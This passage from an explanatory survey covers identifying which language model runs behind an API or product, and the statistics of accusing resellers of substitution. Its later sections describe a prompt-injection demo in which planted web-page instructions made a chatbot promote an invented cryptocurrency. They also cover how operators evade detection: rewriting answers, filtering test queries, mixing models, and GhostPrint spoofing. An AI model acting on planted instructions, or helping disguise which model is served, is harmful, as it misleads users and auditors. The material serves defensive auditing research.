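The hash loses some information. When hashed, the pruned Llama's fingerprint scored only 0.08–0.16 against its relatives, while one pair of unrelated models scored 0.125. With a threshold of 0.2, the test would wrongly reject the pruned model. Hashing also doesn't solve the problem of width, because the random planes must have the same number of dimensions as the fingerprint. Models of different widths therefore need different planes, and their hashes would agree only by chance. Xu and Sheng used hashes for the 76-model test, so this chance-level agreement between models of different widths may have contributed to the clear separation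 between families.

The company then needs to show that it calculated the hash honestly. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. Someone first translates the whole calculation, from weights to hash, into a form that the proof system can handle. This produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The company runs the calculation on its private weights and publishes the hash with a proof, which anyone can check. Xu and Sheng describe this as a theoretical framework, and say that making it work for models with billions of weights is still an engineering challenge.

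HuRef had already proposed such a proof. Its fingerprint is a picture of a dog made by an image generator, and models from the same family have similar pictures.

Neither proposal lets an outsider identify the model behind a closed product. Only someone with the weights can calculate the fingerprint or make the proof, and a company that is hiding its use of Kimi has no reason to do either. Even a valid proof doesn't show which model the product runs on, because the company could prove the origin of one model and serve another. Zeng and colleagues therefore have the company first publish a commitment, a kind of sealed record of the weights that it can't change later. Customers could then check a product's answers against that record, but only if the company also supplied proofs for them.

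## From test results to a verdict

Without access to the weights, a tester can judge a product only by its replies, and every test of those replies is sometimes wrong. The tester therefore has to decide how strong a conclusion the results support, especially when that conclusion amounts to accusing a company of fraud. A 2026 audit of unofficial resellers is a good example because it used two tests, measured their error rates, and later softened some of its conclusions.

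### An audit of 24 endpoints

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't sell their models everywhere, and many researchers in places like China buy access through unofficial resellers. A team at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security calls these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a paper published in March 2026 and later revised. The team searched the code that accompanies academic papers and found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

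The team audited three popular services, labeled A, E and H, and bought access to the same eight models from each: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek. This gave them 24 endpoints, each being one model sold by one service. The team then ran LLMmap, the test with eight fixed questions, against a list of 60 candidate models that included all eight claimed ones.

Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right model but were over 1.25 times as far from its stored signature as the official model was. Lowering the cutoff from 1.25 to 1.2 would have flagged five endpoints instead of three.

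The services also performed differently from the official models. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each of the resellers. On harmful requests, some endpoints gave more harmful answers than the official model and others gave less harmful ones.

The 11 wrong matches are a mixed group:

| Sold as | Closest match | Endpoints |
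|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek V3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Only the first four endpoints look like the classic fraud, in which a seller replaces an expensive model with a small open one from another company. The last four matched a model that costs more than the one on sale. Service E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Google charged $2.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so E would have lost money on the swap if it paid anything like the official price. It seems more likely that the test confused two closely related models or that someone along the route had redirected an old name to a newer version. (Service A is a different matter.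 It charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have supplied the newer model at a profit.)

DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat were two modes of one model, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Those two endpoints may therefore have served the right model in the wrong mode. A customer who paid for reasoning would still have good reason to complain, but could not fairly accuse the seller of switching models.

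### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

The team checked its LLMmap results with a second method, Model Equality Testing (MET), from the paper of the same name by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the official model and to the endpoint, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

To measure how similar two answers are, MET counts the positions at which they have the same character. It averages this count over pairs of official answers, over pairs of endpoint answers, and over mixed pairs. The test statistic is

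*D* = (official average) + (endpoint average) − 2 × (mixed average)

Suppose the official model answers "cat", "cat" and "car", and the endpoint answers "cot", "cot" and "dog". "Cat" and "car" agree in two positions, as do "cat" and "cot", while "cat" and "dog" agree in none. Pairs of official answers agree in 2.33 positions on average, endpoint pairs in 1.67 and mixed pairs in 1.11, so *D* is about 1.78. If both sets came from the same distribution, *D* would be zero on average.

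The tester must then find out how often a value this large would occur by chance. One way is to pool all the answers, then repeatedly divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate *D*. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a *D* at least as large as the real one. Six answers can form two groups of three in only ten ways. The real division gives the largest *D* of the ten, but the p-value is still 0.1, which is too high to conclude anything. In practice the tester needs hundreds of answers.

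Gao and colleagues had models continue short passages from Wikipedia. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time (the median across versions). When they swapped in a different model, the test always detected the change, except with some pairs of Llama models, where it did so about three-quarters of the time.

"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 Llama endpoints from nine hosting companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. The test flagged 11 endpoints, meaning that they produced different text from the weights Meta had released. This can happen even when the host hasn't swapped in another model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about equally far from Meta's version of Llama 3 8B, each at a distance of 0.03. But Perplexity's answers resembled one another more than Meta's did, which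 could result from a change in the sampling settings.

MET can therefore detect a difference but can't identify the model. It compares an endpoint with one reference, and many models and settings could be equally far from that reference. LLMmap names a model, but only by choosing the closest one on its list.

In the revised CISPA audit, LLMmap flagged 14 endpoints (11 wrong matches and three distant ones) and MET flagged 15. Both tests flagged the same 13 endpoints. The results differed for Gemini 2.5 Flash at services E and H, where LLMmap found the right model at a normal distance but MET found different output. This suggests that the services ran the right model with altered settings.

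### How often is a flag correct?

To measure how often each test is wrong, the CISPA team set up honest and dishonest endpoints of its own:

| | LLMmap | MET |
|---|---|---|
| Honest endpoints wrongly flagged (false positives) | 3% | 4.67% |
| Substituted endpoints missed (false negatives) | 5% | 18.67% |

It is tempting to read the 3% as meaning that a flag is right 97% of the time. But how often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all endpoints that cheat. Suppose a tester runs LLMmap on 1,000 endpoints:

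| Share that cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest endpoints flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 475 | 15 | 97% |
| A tenth | 95 | 27 | 78% |
| A hundredth | 9.5 | 29.7 | 24% |

In the last row, only 10 endpoints are cheating, but the test wrongly flags 3% of the 990 honest ones, or about 30. Three out of four accusations would be false, even though the test is just as accurate as before.

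The same calculation can be done with likelihood ratios. LLMmap is 0.95 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 32 times as likely to flag a cheating endpoint as an honest one. If a tenth of endpoints cheat, the prior odds of cheating are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to about 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 78%.

Choosing the right base rate is difficult. If the trial error rates apply to the 24 audited endpoints, 11 wrong matches imply that about 47% were substituted: (0.458 − 0.03) ÷ (0.95 − 0.03). The base rate in the first row may therefore be roughly right for anonymous resellers. It would be a poor assumption for an established company that buys its model directly from the vendor and could lose a contract. A tester should start with much lower odds of substitution for the chemistry app described earlier than for service A.

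Testing many endpoints makes at least one false alarm more likely. If all 24 endpoints had served the models they advertised, the chance of at least one false alarm from LLMmap would have been 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Someone who tests dozens of products and publishes only the one that failed may well be publishing a false alarm.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. If one endpoint in a hundred cheats, an endpoint that fails LLMmap has about a 24% chance of being a cheat, and one that also fails MET has about an 85% chance. But if every honest endpoint that LLMmap wrongly flags also fails MET, the chance after failing both is only about 21%, so the second test adds nothing. The figure for real resellers is probably somewhere in between, because the same hidden system prompt can change the answers to both tests.

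The trial rates also apply only to endpoints like those in the trial. If an honest reseller does something the team didn't simulate, its chance of being falsely flagged could be much higher than 3%.

### The nearest model may not be near

*Real Money, Fake Models* reports that two services claiming to sell GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. If this is right, customers paid for one of the best models of 2025 and got one that could run on a gaming PC.

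The two endpoints' scores on a hard math competition give good reason to doubt it. They were only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024, would presumably have done far worse. The audit notes that the gap is much smaller than one would expect and suggests that a substitute can score close to the real model on standard tests, but that seems unlikely for GLM-4-9B.

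The distances are also suspicious. The eight official models were between 11.83 and 20.01 from their own stored signatures. The two "GPT-5" endpoints were 20.88 and 23.50 from GLM-4-9B's signature, so neither was as close to its supposed match as any official model was to its own. The same is true of the DeepSeek endpoint that matched Gemma, at 23.40. Of the four matches to another company's model, only Qwen2.5-7B was within the normal range, at 17.43. (The right comparison for GLM would be a real copy of GLM-4-9B, tested in the same way.)

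A closed-set test produces this kind of result when the true model isn't on the list. The 60 candidates included GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not the cheaper GPT-5-nano, any Claude 4 model, or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which was among the 20 most used models on OpenRouter that November. If a reseller had substituted gpt-oss-120B, LLMmap would still have matched it to one of the 60 candidates. GPT-5 itself might also have matched another candidate more closely if it ran with a hidden system prompt or less reasoning.

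There is fairly strong evidence that these endpoints differed from the official GPT-5, since MET also flagged both, but only weak evidence that they ran GLM-4-9B.

This problem gets worse as a list ages. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) makes the general point that a test limited to a fixed set of models is less useful when new ones keep appearing. The remedy is to allow the answer "none of these". Li and colleagues give that answer unless the best match leads the runner-up by a minimum margin. This rule can fail when a product is far from every candidate but less far from one than from the rest. An upper limit on the distance would catch that case, so testers should use both.

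Good open-set tests exist. *CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, tested its method on 20 known models and five left off its list. With the threshold set to wrongly reject about 5% of known models, it recognized 89.9% of the unknown models as unknown and identified the known ones with 94.7% accuracy. FLIPS did much worse at spotting unknown versions of known models, since a new configuration of an old model is much harder to notice than a new model.

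### Innocent reasons for a failed test

Even an endpoint that really does differ from the official one may be running the right model. These are the main alternatives to check:

| Cause | How it can mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Version update | The vendor moves a model name to a newer version, so old reference answers no longer fit | Query the official model again and compare dated versions |
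| Quantization | Storing the weights less precisely changes some answers | If the weights are public, test a quantized copy |
| Reasoning settings | Less reasoning lowers accuracy and changes the style of answers | Run the official model at several reasoning levels |
| System prompt or sampling settings | They change the wording of nearly every answer | Test the official model with several plausible settings |
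| Routing | Different requests go to different hosts or models | Repeat the test in separate sessions and look for two distinct kinds of answer |

Some of these are innocent only in that the model's name is correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own signature at all three resellers but still lost about 47 percentage points on the medical questions. The CISPA team guesses that the resellers had switched off or cut back its reasoning to save money. That would fit the evidence, but such a uniform drop at all three could also come from a shared supplier or something in the audit's own setup.

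Zhang and colleagues, whose method detects resellers that send some requests to a cheaper model, do not count reduced reasoning as cheating, because a reseller that charges by the token earns nothing extra from it. A hospital using the model would probably disagree, so it is clearer to report "wrong model" and "worse service" as separate findings.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how easily a test can flag an honest provider as dishonest. Hosting companies choose their own sampling settings and often don't document them. One model's developer even used an unusual setting on its own service, a penalty that discourages repetition. When the researchers left such penalties out of the range of settings they treated as honest, their test wrongly flagged the developer as having replaced its own model with another.

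Their solution is to compare an endpoint with many honest versions of the model at once:

1. Using the weights of the claimed model, calculate how surprising each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it.
2. Find the single temperature setting that makes the answers as a whole look most normal. This absorbs changes that affect every answer, such as a different sampling setting.
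3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. A few are normal, but a substitute model produces more of them.
4. Flag the endpoint only if the count is higher than it would usually be under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false positive rate was never above 6.9%. When a seller sent a tenth of 200 requests to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In one trial, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the test never detected it. When the researchers adjusted MET to tolerate the same honest configurations, it failed completely to detect a 10% substitution, so making a test more tolerant of honest sellers can stop it from detecting partial cheating.

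API-TAIL needs the model's weights, so it can't check whether a seller that claims to offer GPT-5 really does. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts that a model only just knows. A model may give the same wrong answer to an obscure question every time, while other models give different answers. The tester collects questions that the official model answers consistently under several settings, then asks that model all of them again to measure how often its answers change.

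Suppose the official model contradicts itself on 5 out of 100 questions. Its true rate of self-contradiction could be higher than 5%, so the method uses the 99% upper confidence bound, about 12.6%. If the endpoint also answers 100 questions, it fails only if it disagrees with the official answers on 19 or more. An endpoint with a true disagreement rate of 12.6% would fail about 4% of the time.

In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could have made a seller money and passed all 16 honest endpoints. It also made no mistakes under six configurations, while four rival methods, including LLMmap and MET, made some. When Fang and colleagues tried it on 28 real endpoints at six resellers, it flagged seven. They describe these as "statistically inconsistent with their references" and don't claim to know what the endpoints were running.

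### Hunter Alpha and other anonymous models

Public guesses about a model's identity are rarely so careful. On March 11, 2026, a powerful free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name. Many people suspected it was DeepSeek V4, which the industry had been expecting for months.

Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reported some of the clues to Hunter Alpha's origin. The model's replies described it as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same cutoff as DeepSeek's.

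A week later, Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, said the model was its own (The Standard, *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*; RTHK, *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'*, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*, it was an internal test version of MiMo-V2-Pro, built by a team led by a former DeepSeek researcher.

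The clues, a Chinese developer and a training cutoff of May 2025, were real and would have narrowed the list, but they fitted models other than DeepSeek's. People also made a closed-set mistake by comparing the mystery model only with DeepSeek V4, which they were waiting for, and few seem to have considered that the developer might be a phone company.

Later guesses rested on better evidence. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a Chinese survey of such launches, describes how users linked another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, to Zhipu's GLM family by comparing its tokenizer, error messages and some of its writing habits. Zhipu had also already launched GLM-5 anonymously, as Pony Alpha. But as of August 24, Zhipu hadn't confirmed the link, and the article rightly calls it a guess.

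Users disagreed about which model was behind Union Alpha, which appeared in September. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* quotes one who thought it wrote like GPT and another who had seen many people call it a GLM model. A third, who had run 157 tests on it, declined to name a vendor and dismissed the community's fingerprinting as rumor.

### A procedure for reaching a verdict

*Real Money, Fake Models* recommends that researchers test a reseller in four stages (LLMmap, MET, repeated benchmark runs, and a check of who owns the business) and avoid any endpoint that fails even one. This is sensible advice for a buyer, who loses little by choosing another seller, but it would be too strict a standard for accusing someone. If LLMmap and MET make independent errors, those two tests alone would flag about 7.5% of honest endpoints.

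A tester who plans to publish a conclusion needs a stricter procedure:

1. Write down the claim, the list of candidates and the cutoffs before looking at any results. Moving the cutoff from 1.25 to 1.2 would have added two endpoints to the CISPA list.
2. Query the official model on the same day as the product, with the same prompts and settings. If the product doesn't name its model, do this for every serious candidate.
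3. Repeat each test in at least three separate sessions, and save the raw replies with their dates. Differences between the official model's own sessions show how much variation is normal.
4. Use two methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. LLMmap and MET both react to a change in wording. A refusal profile combined with questions about obscure facts would be a better pair, because a cautious system prompt can change what a model refuses but is less likely to change which wrong date it gives for a minor battle.
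5. Allow "none of these", with both a minimum lead over the runner-up and a maximum distance.
6. Work through the innocent causes. Where possible, reproduce them with the official model and see whether it then fails the same test.
7. Retest anything that failed a few days later, preferably from a new account. All 17 services in the audit often changed their suppliers, so a different result might mean that the first was a false alarm or that the service had changed.
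8. Estimate the base rate, and say how the conclusion would change if it were ten times lower.

Asking the operator for an explanation is often a good last step, because one email might confirm a setting that takes weeks to infer. But asking can also change the behavior being studied, so the CISPA team did not contact the resellers. It did report its findings to the official vendors. It also notified researchers whose papers were affected, framing the notices as alerts about where their data came from, not as accusations of misconduct.

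### Saying no more than the evidence shows

The final report should match its wording to the kind of evidence behind it:

| Evidence | Reasonable wording |
|---|---|
| The endpoint passed every test | "We found no sign of substitution." |
| MET alone found a difference | "On this date, its output differed from that of the official GPT-5." |
| LLMmap alone named another model | "Of the 60 models we compared, it was most similar to GLM-4-9B." |
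| Two different methods and a retest agree, and the innocent causes don't fit | "It probably was not running GPT-5." |
| As above, and one candidate also fits closely in an open-set test | "It was probably running this model or a close relative." |
| The vendor or operator confirmed it | "It runs on this model." |

Most of these sentences are weaker claims than "fake GPT-5". The first row is worded cautiously because passing the tests doesn't prove that the model is genuine. A good enough imitation could pass both LLMmap and MET, as the audit acknowledges.

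The CISPA team also moved in this direction. In the first version of its paper, the team wrote that the tests gave "direct evidence of deception". In the revised version, it calls the matches "evidence consistent with model substitution" and says that a failed test doesn't by itself identify the model behind an endpoint. But it also says that a mismatch between the name an endpoint is sold under and the model its fingerprint matches establishes a deceptive claim. A closed-set match is too weak to establish that, especially one as distant as the GLM-4-9B match.

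"Deceptive" also suggests that the seller knew. Service E bought access from more than 54 suppliers, some openly labeled as having undisclosed origins. The CISPA team chose endpoints that E had labeled as official, and E may have believed those labels. The replies can show that customers didn't get what they paid for, but not which company in the chain switched the model.

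## What attackers gain from knowing the model, and how operators hide or fake it

Customers, auditors and researchers can use most of the tests described so far, but attackers can also use them to prepare an attack. These tests also rely on the operator not trying to fool the tester, and an operator who knows how they work can interfere with them.

### What an attacker can do with a model's name

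Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap for the first stage of a security test, in which the tester finds out what the target runs on. An attacker who learns which model the target uses can start with attacks known to work on it. Some models also have weaknesses of their own, such as glitch tokens or a flaw in certain designs that lets one user's text affect the answers another user gets.

The attacker can also practice in private, on a downloaded copy if the model is open or through access bought from the vendor if it is closed. Either way, the operator sees only a few odd questions and then the finished attack. Pasquini and colleagues say that vendors usually don't limit the number of prompts, though a vendor that checks accounts for risky requests may now notice the attacker practicing.

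The same reasoning applies to filters. An attacker who uses a test like AP-Test to recognize a public guardrail could download it and look for harmful text it misses.

Identifying the model probably helps attackers least when they want to copy its abilities. A company can train its own model on a product's answers without knowing which model produced them. Knowing the name mainly helps the copier judge whether the answers are worth having and find out where to buy them directly.

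There is little evidence of how much knowing the model's name helps an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues give one demonstration, on their own chatbot with web search. LLMmap correctly identified the model as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The researchers then used their own copy of that model to prepare hidden instructions, which they placed on a web page. When the chatbot read the page, it recommended an invented cryptocurrency. But they didn't test instructions written without knowledge of the model, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the identification helped. They write that such tailored attacks succeed much more often, citing an earlier paper for the comparison. Some attacks developed on one model also work on others, and knowing the name helps less with those.

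### Is it worth keeping the model secret?

Supporters of secrecy argue that it makes attacks harder, since an attacker who has to identify the model first spends extra time and might get noticed. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) treats identification as a security risk in itself, and adds that it lets competitors analyze a company's product.

The main argument against secrecy is that it adds little to an attacker's work. LLMmap can often identify a model with three questions, and running AdaptPrint costs only a few cents. Li and colleagues found that the right model was among AdaptPrint's top three guesses 90.3% of the time, so an attacker can prepare for all three and try each in turn. A customer who wants to accuse a seller of fraud has to be much more certain, so secrecy may hinder the customer more than the attacker.

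Customers who don't know the model also can't easily judge what it can do or whether the price is fair. Li and colleagues point out that an operator can also hide a license breach, such as selling access to a model whose license forbids commercial use.

Operators also have commercial reasons not to name the model. A company that names its supplier shows customers where they could buy something similar for less and competitors how to match the product. If it stays silent, it can also switch to a cheaper model without explaining the change. A contract with the vendor might require silence, but such contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how common this is. In Cursor's case, the license may have required the company to disclose the model.

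Overall, secrecy seems to buy little security. The commercial reasons are more convincing, but they mostly benefit the operator.

### Choosing questions by reinforcement learning

Keeping the model secret protects even less if a test can identify it with fewer questions. Kurian and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used reinforcement learning to find a very short list of questions. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 50 questions and collected answers from nine small open models under 75 random settings.

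A program then learned to choose from the 50 questions. On each attempt, it chose up to 12, one at a time. LLMmap's classifier was trained from scratch on the answers, and the program received a reward that rose with the classifier's accuracy and fell if the list got long. Because the reward came after the whole list was chosen, the program could learn to find sets of questions that work well only together. LLMmap's own greedy search can miss such sets because it evaluates each question as soon as it adds it.

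It selected three questions. With these, the classifier identified the right model in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three questions picked at random from the same pool. Eight of the 21 extra successes were on one model, SmolLM2.

The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. It doesn't include a greedy search on the same pool, and there are only 19,600 ways to choose three questions from 50. The settings also varied the randomness and repetitiveness of the answers but not the system prompt, so the three questions would probably work less well on a real product.

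### Hiding the refusals

An operator who wants to hide the model can start by replacing its most revealing answers. Pasquini and colleagues tested software that scans each answer for the name of the model or vendor and for common refusal phrases. It replaces any answer containing one with either "I cannot answer that" or the answer of another model picked at random. Each version cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random answers worked better because they gave the tester false evidence instead of none.

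Both versions make the product worse. The fixed sentence removes the explanations and offers of help that newer models include in their refusals. The random answer is riskier, since the replacement model might comply with a dangerous request that the original refused.

Neither version works for long against a tester who adapts. LLMmap stayed about as accurate when Pasquini and colleagues replaced its questions about identity and harm with other kinds. They conclude that operators probably can't prevent identification without making the model less useful, because any ordinary answer reveals something about the model that wrote it.

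A fixed refusal sentence also doesn't change which requests the product refuses. To disguise that pattern, the operator would have to refuse harmless requests or answer ones the model would normally decline.

### Rewriting every answer

Kurian and colleagues tested a broader defense, in which a second model rewords every answer before the user sees it. They used the same nine models, which LLMmap had identified correctly in 178 of 180 runs. The rewriter was chosen at random each time from the other eight.

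Across seven sets of instructions for the rewriter, LLMmap's accuracy ranged from 24% with the set that hid the model best to 47% with the worst. The rewritten answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97.

A high similarity score doesn't prove that an answer is still correct. A rewriter could change a date or a drug dose and barely affect the score, and the study didn't check the answers for accuracy. Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that the exact wording is often lost, which matters for code and quotations. The operator also has to pay for two models, and the user has to wait for both.

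The defense is weaker against someone who repeats the test. With the best instructions, LLMmap identified the rewriter in about 17% of runs, but there were eight possible rewriters, so each came up only about 2% of the time. The true model came up in 24% of runs, so it would probably stand out after a few dozen. Kurian and colleagues warn that such a pattern could emerge.

A better detector might not need so many runs. *FDLLM* (2025) presents one built on 90,000 texts from 20 models, and reports that it withstands polishing, translation and synonym replacement much better than earlier detectors. Nobody seems to have tried it on Kurian and colleagues' rewritten answers.

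### Recognizing the test

The operator can also watch for the test questions. A simple blocklist fails as soon as the tester rewords a question, but the off-topic filters that many products already have can block a whole test by accident. The filters that rejected most of LLMmap's questions in Li and colleagues' trial also rejected 399 of MET's 450 Wikipedia prompts and 112 of ZeroPrint's 180 coding prompts.

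Tests with strange-looking questions are especially easy to block. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* examines ten methods that model owners use to prove that someone else is serving their model. It assumes that the host has the weights and wants to avoid detection. The host evaded every check for eight of the methods, 94% of the checks for the ninth, and 65% for the tenth.

Some of these methods use strings of nearly random characters, which a small language model can recognize as improbable text, so the host can decline to answer them. TRAP's suffixes come from the same algorithm, so they probably have the same weakness, although the paper didn't attack TRAP. Other methods train the model to give a secret reply to a secret question. The model is unusually confident when it gives a memorized reply, so the host can detect and block it. In one such case, the model kept more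 than 95% of its normal performance.

How well a host can evade a test depends on how much it knows about the test. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) found that a host that knew the exact questions and expected answers could retrain its model to evade the test completely. A host that knew the method but not the answers did much worse, and one that knew only the general idea left nearly all of its models detectable. Testers therefore have reason to keep their questions private and replace them often.

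A dishonest reseller can send anything that looks like a test to the genuine model, which is cheaper than retraining. Zhang and colleagues, whose test for diluted services asks for random digits, tried to disguise their questions, but a simple classifier recognized three of four disguised versions. With eight queries, the test still identified six Qwen models at least 99% of the time under every wording, provided the reference answers came from the same wording.

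Zhang and colleagues asked five commercial models to write the test's random digits inside a line of a computer log. This got past a filter that looked for answers consisting only of zeros and ones. A router that identified the purpose of the question, however it was worded, could still defeat the test. The researchers suggest asking for a few random digits at the start of a real task, because the reseller would then have to recognize the test inside ordinary work.

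### Mixing models

A seller can also hide a cheap model by using it for only some requests. Suppose that half of the cheap model's answers contain something that the promised model would almost never write. If the seller diverts a share *ε* of requests, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in *m* queries is

1 − (1 − *ε*/2)ᵐ

At *ε* = 0.1, the tester needs 59 queries for a 95% chance, and at *ε* = 0.05 the number roughly doubles to 119. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. For a typical pair, they needed about 8 queries to detect a 40% share, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%.

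Closely related models are harder to tell apart because neither writes much that the other wouldn't. For these pairs, halving the mixed-in model's share of responses can quadruple the number of queries needed to detect it. Of the 272 pairs tried, 54 were too similar or had too few distinctive habits to test reliably. A seller who wants to avoid detection would therefore do best to mix in a smaller model from the same family.

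A seller is also harder to catch if it sends requests to the cheap model in long runs. In a simulation with 80 queries and 30% of requests going to the cheap model, the test always detected the cheating when the seller chose a model separately for each request, but only 77% of the time when the seller switched models in blocks of about 16 requests. A tester can reduce this problem by spreading the queries over several sessions.

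### Passing off a cheap model as an expensive one

All these methods hide the model. A seller can go further and train a cheap model to pass as a particular expensive one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) calls this fingerprint spoofing and presents a method for it, GhostPrint.

Zhang, Li and Wang imagine a company that sells access to a strong model but serves a weaker one. The company knows how customers test for substitution and what kind of questions they ask, but not the exact questions. It can retrain the weak model to pass the test, but the model must not get worse at ordinary tasks, and the training must cost little enough to keep the fraud profitable. They assume the company knows the test method because they think an audit has to publish its method to be credible. A tester can publish the method and still write new questions for each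 audit.

A small model can't imitate a much larger one in everything, but it only has to imitate it on the test. The paper supports this with a proof about a single layer of a model. Let *R* be the difference between the two models' weights in that layer, and let *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on measure how much the test questions vary in each independent direction, from most to least. If the size of the adjustment is *r*, the best achievable average squared error is at most

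|*R*|² × (*λ*ᵣ₊₁ + *λ*ᵣ₊₂ + …)

Suppose the questions vary in four directions, by 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, and *r* = 2. Only 1.1 of the total 16.1, or 7%, is left over. If the variation were more even, say 5, 4, 4 and 3.1, 44% would be left. A test whose questions vary more evenly is therefore harder to fake, at least in this simplified setting.

GhostPrint trains the weak model on the strong model's answers to questions like those in the customer's test. It also builds its own version of that test, has the weak model write several answers to each question, and trains it further on the answers that best fool the test. The training takes little compute because it changes only a small set of added weights.

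The paper tries this within three families of small open models from 2024. Each cell below gives the percentage of tests the cheap model passed before training, then after, with the genuine model's score in brackets. "Word habits" is the classifier by Sun and colleagues.

| Imitation | LLMmap | Word habits | MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12 → 95 (92) | 7 → 59 (99) | 7 → 23 (100) |
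| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4 → 76 (81) | 7 → 71 (99) | 33 → 40 (97) |
| Phi-3-mini as Phi-3-medium | 6 → 80 (91) | 29 → 64 (77) | 43 → 60 (97) |

LLMmap did worst, accepting the fake Gemma slightly more often than the real one, probably because LLMmap's questions are so much alike. Simpler tricks were less effective against it. Rewriting the cheap model's answers worked at most 40% of the time, and sending recognized test questions to the real model worked 35–70% of the time.

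The table overstates how well any single fake did, because each figure comes from the best of several training recipes. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the word-habit test only 31% of the time. When Zhang, Li and Wang combined the training for all three tests in one model, the fake Gemma passed them 86%, 55% and 17% of the time. If the results are independent, it would pass all three about 8% of the time, compared with about 12% for Qwen2 and 21% for Phi-3. A customer who runs several tests is therefore much harder to fool.

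The MET results come from a very small version of that test, with ten answers to a single prompt. Even the untrained Phi-3-mini passed it 43% of the time. With 1,000 answers, MET rejected every fake. According to the paper, that is too expensive for frequent use, but Gao and colleagues ran their MET audits for less than a dollar each, so a company with a large bill could probably afford a larger audit occasionally.

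Fooling LLMmap was much harder with a model from another family. Gemma 2B never passed as Qwen2 7B, and Qwen2 1.5B passed as Gemma 7B only 6% of the time. But both fooled the word-habit classifier more than 95% of the time. That classifier had learned to separate only two models, so a fake may have passed just by no longer resembling the smaller model, whereas LLMmap had to distinguish among 52.

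A spoofed model also doesn't become more capable. On a standard set of school math problems, the fake Gemma solved 9% and the genuine Gemma 7B solved 50%. A customer could detect that fraud with a few dozen math problems, without fingerprinting. The gap was smaller for Phi-3, where the fake solved 78% and the genuine model solved 86%, so a short math test might miss the fake.

Zhang, Li and Wang present the attack as a reason to develop more robust tests, but offer no specific defense. Their theory supports using more varied questions and stronger classifiers. They also suggest that vendors like OpenAI or Google could use the attack to secretly serve weaker versions of their own models, but give no evidence that any have. They haven't tried the method on models as large as the ones those companies sell.

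### Can a seller fake refusals?

The wording of refusals is easy to fake, with a line in the system prompt or a little distillation.

It should be harder to fake a refusal profile, because the cheap model has to refuse the right prompts, including ones that it never saw in training. Suppose an imitator makes the same choice as the real model on 80% of new borderline prompts, and the real model agrees with its own earlier choices on 95%. The tester rejects the product if it disagrees with the saved answers too often:

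| New prompts | Disagreements needed to fail | Real model fails | Imitator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1% | 32% |
| 50 | 7 | 1% | 90% |

These figures are invented and assume that the disagreements are independent. They show why a tester needs many new prompts, but not how accurate a real imitator would be. The GhostPrint experiments don't show that either, because they didn't measure refusals separately.

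A system prompt or further training can easily change how often a model refuses, but it is unknown whether a seller can also make one model refuse the same prompts as another. One way to find out would be to train a cheap model on an expensive model's responses to half of a prompt set like FalseReject, then compare which prompts the two refuse in the other half.

Even if a model's refusals are hard to imitate, a seller may be able to avoid imitating them by sending only dangerous-sounding prompts to the genuine model and letting a cheap model answer everything else. Such prompts are easy to recognize, and the cost would be low because they probably make up a small share of most products' traffic. The product would then have a genuine refusal profile, so a tester who relies on refusals should also test its answers to ordinary questions.

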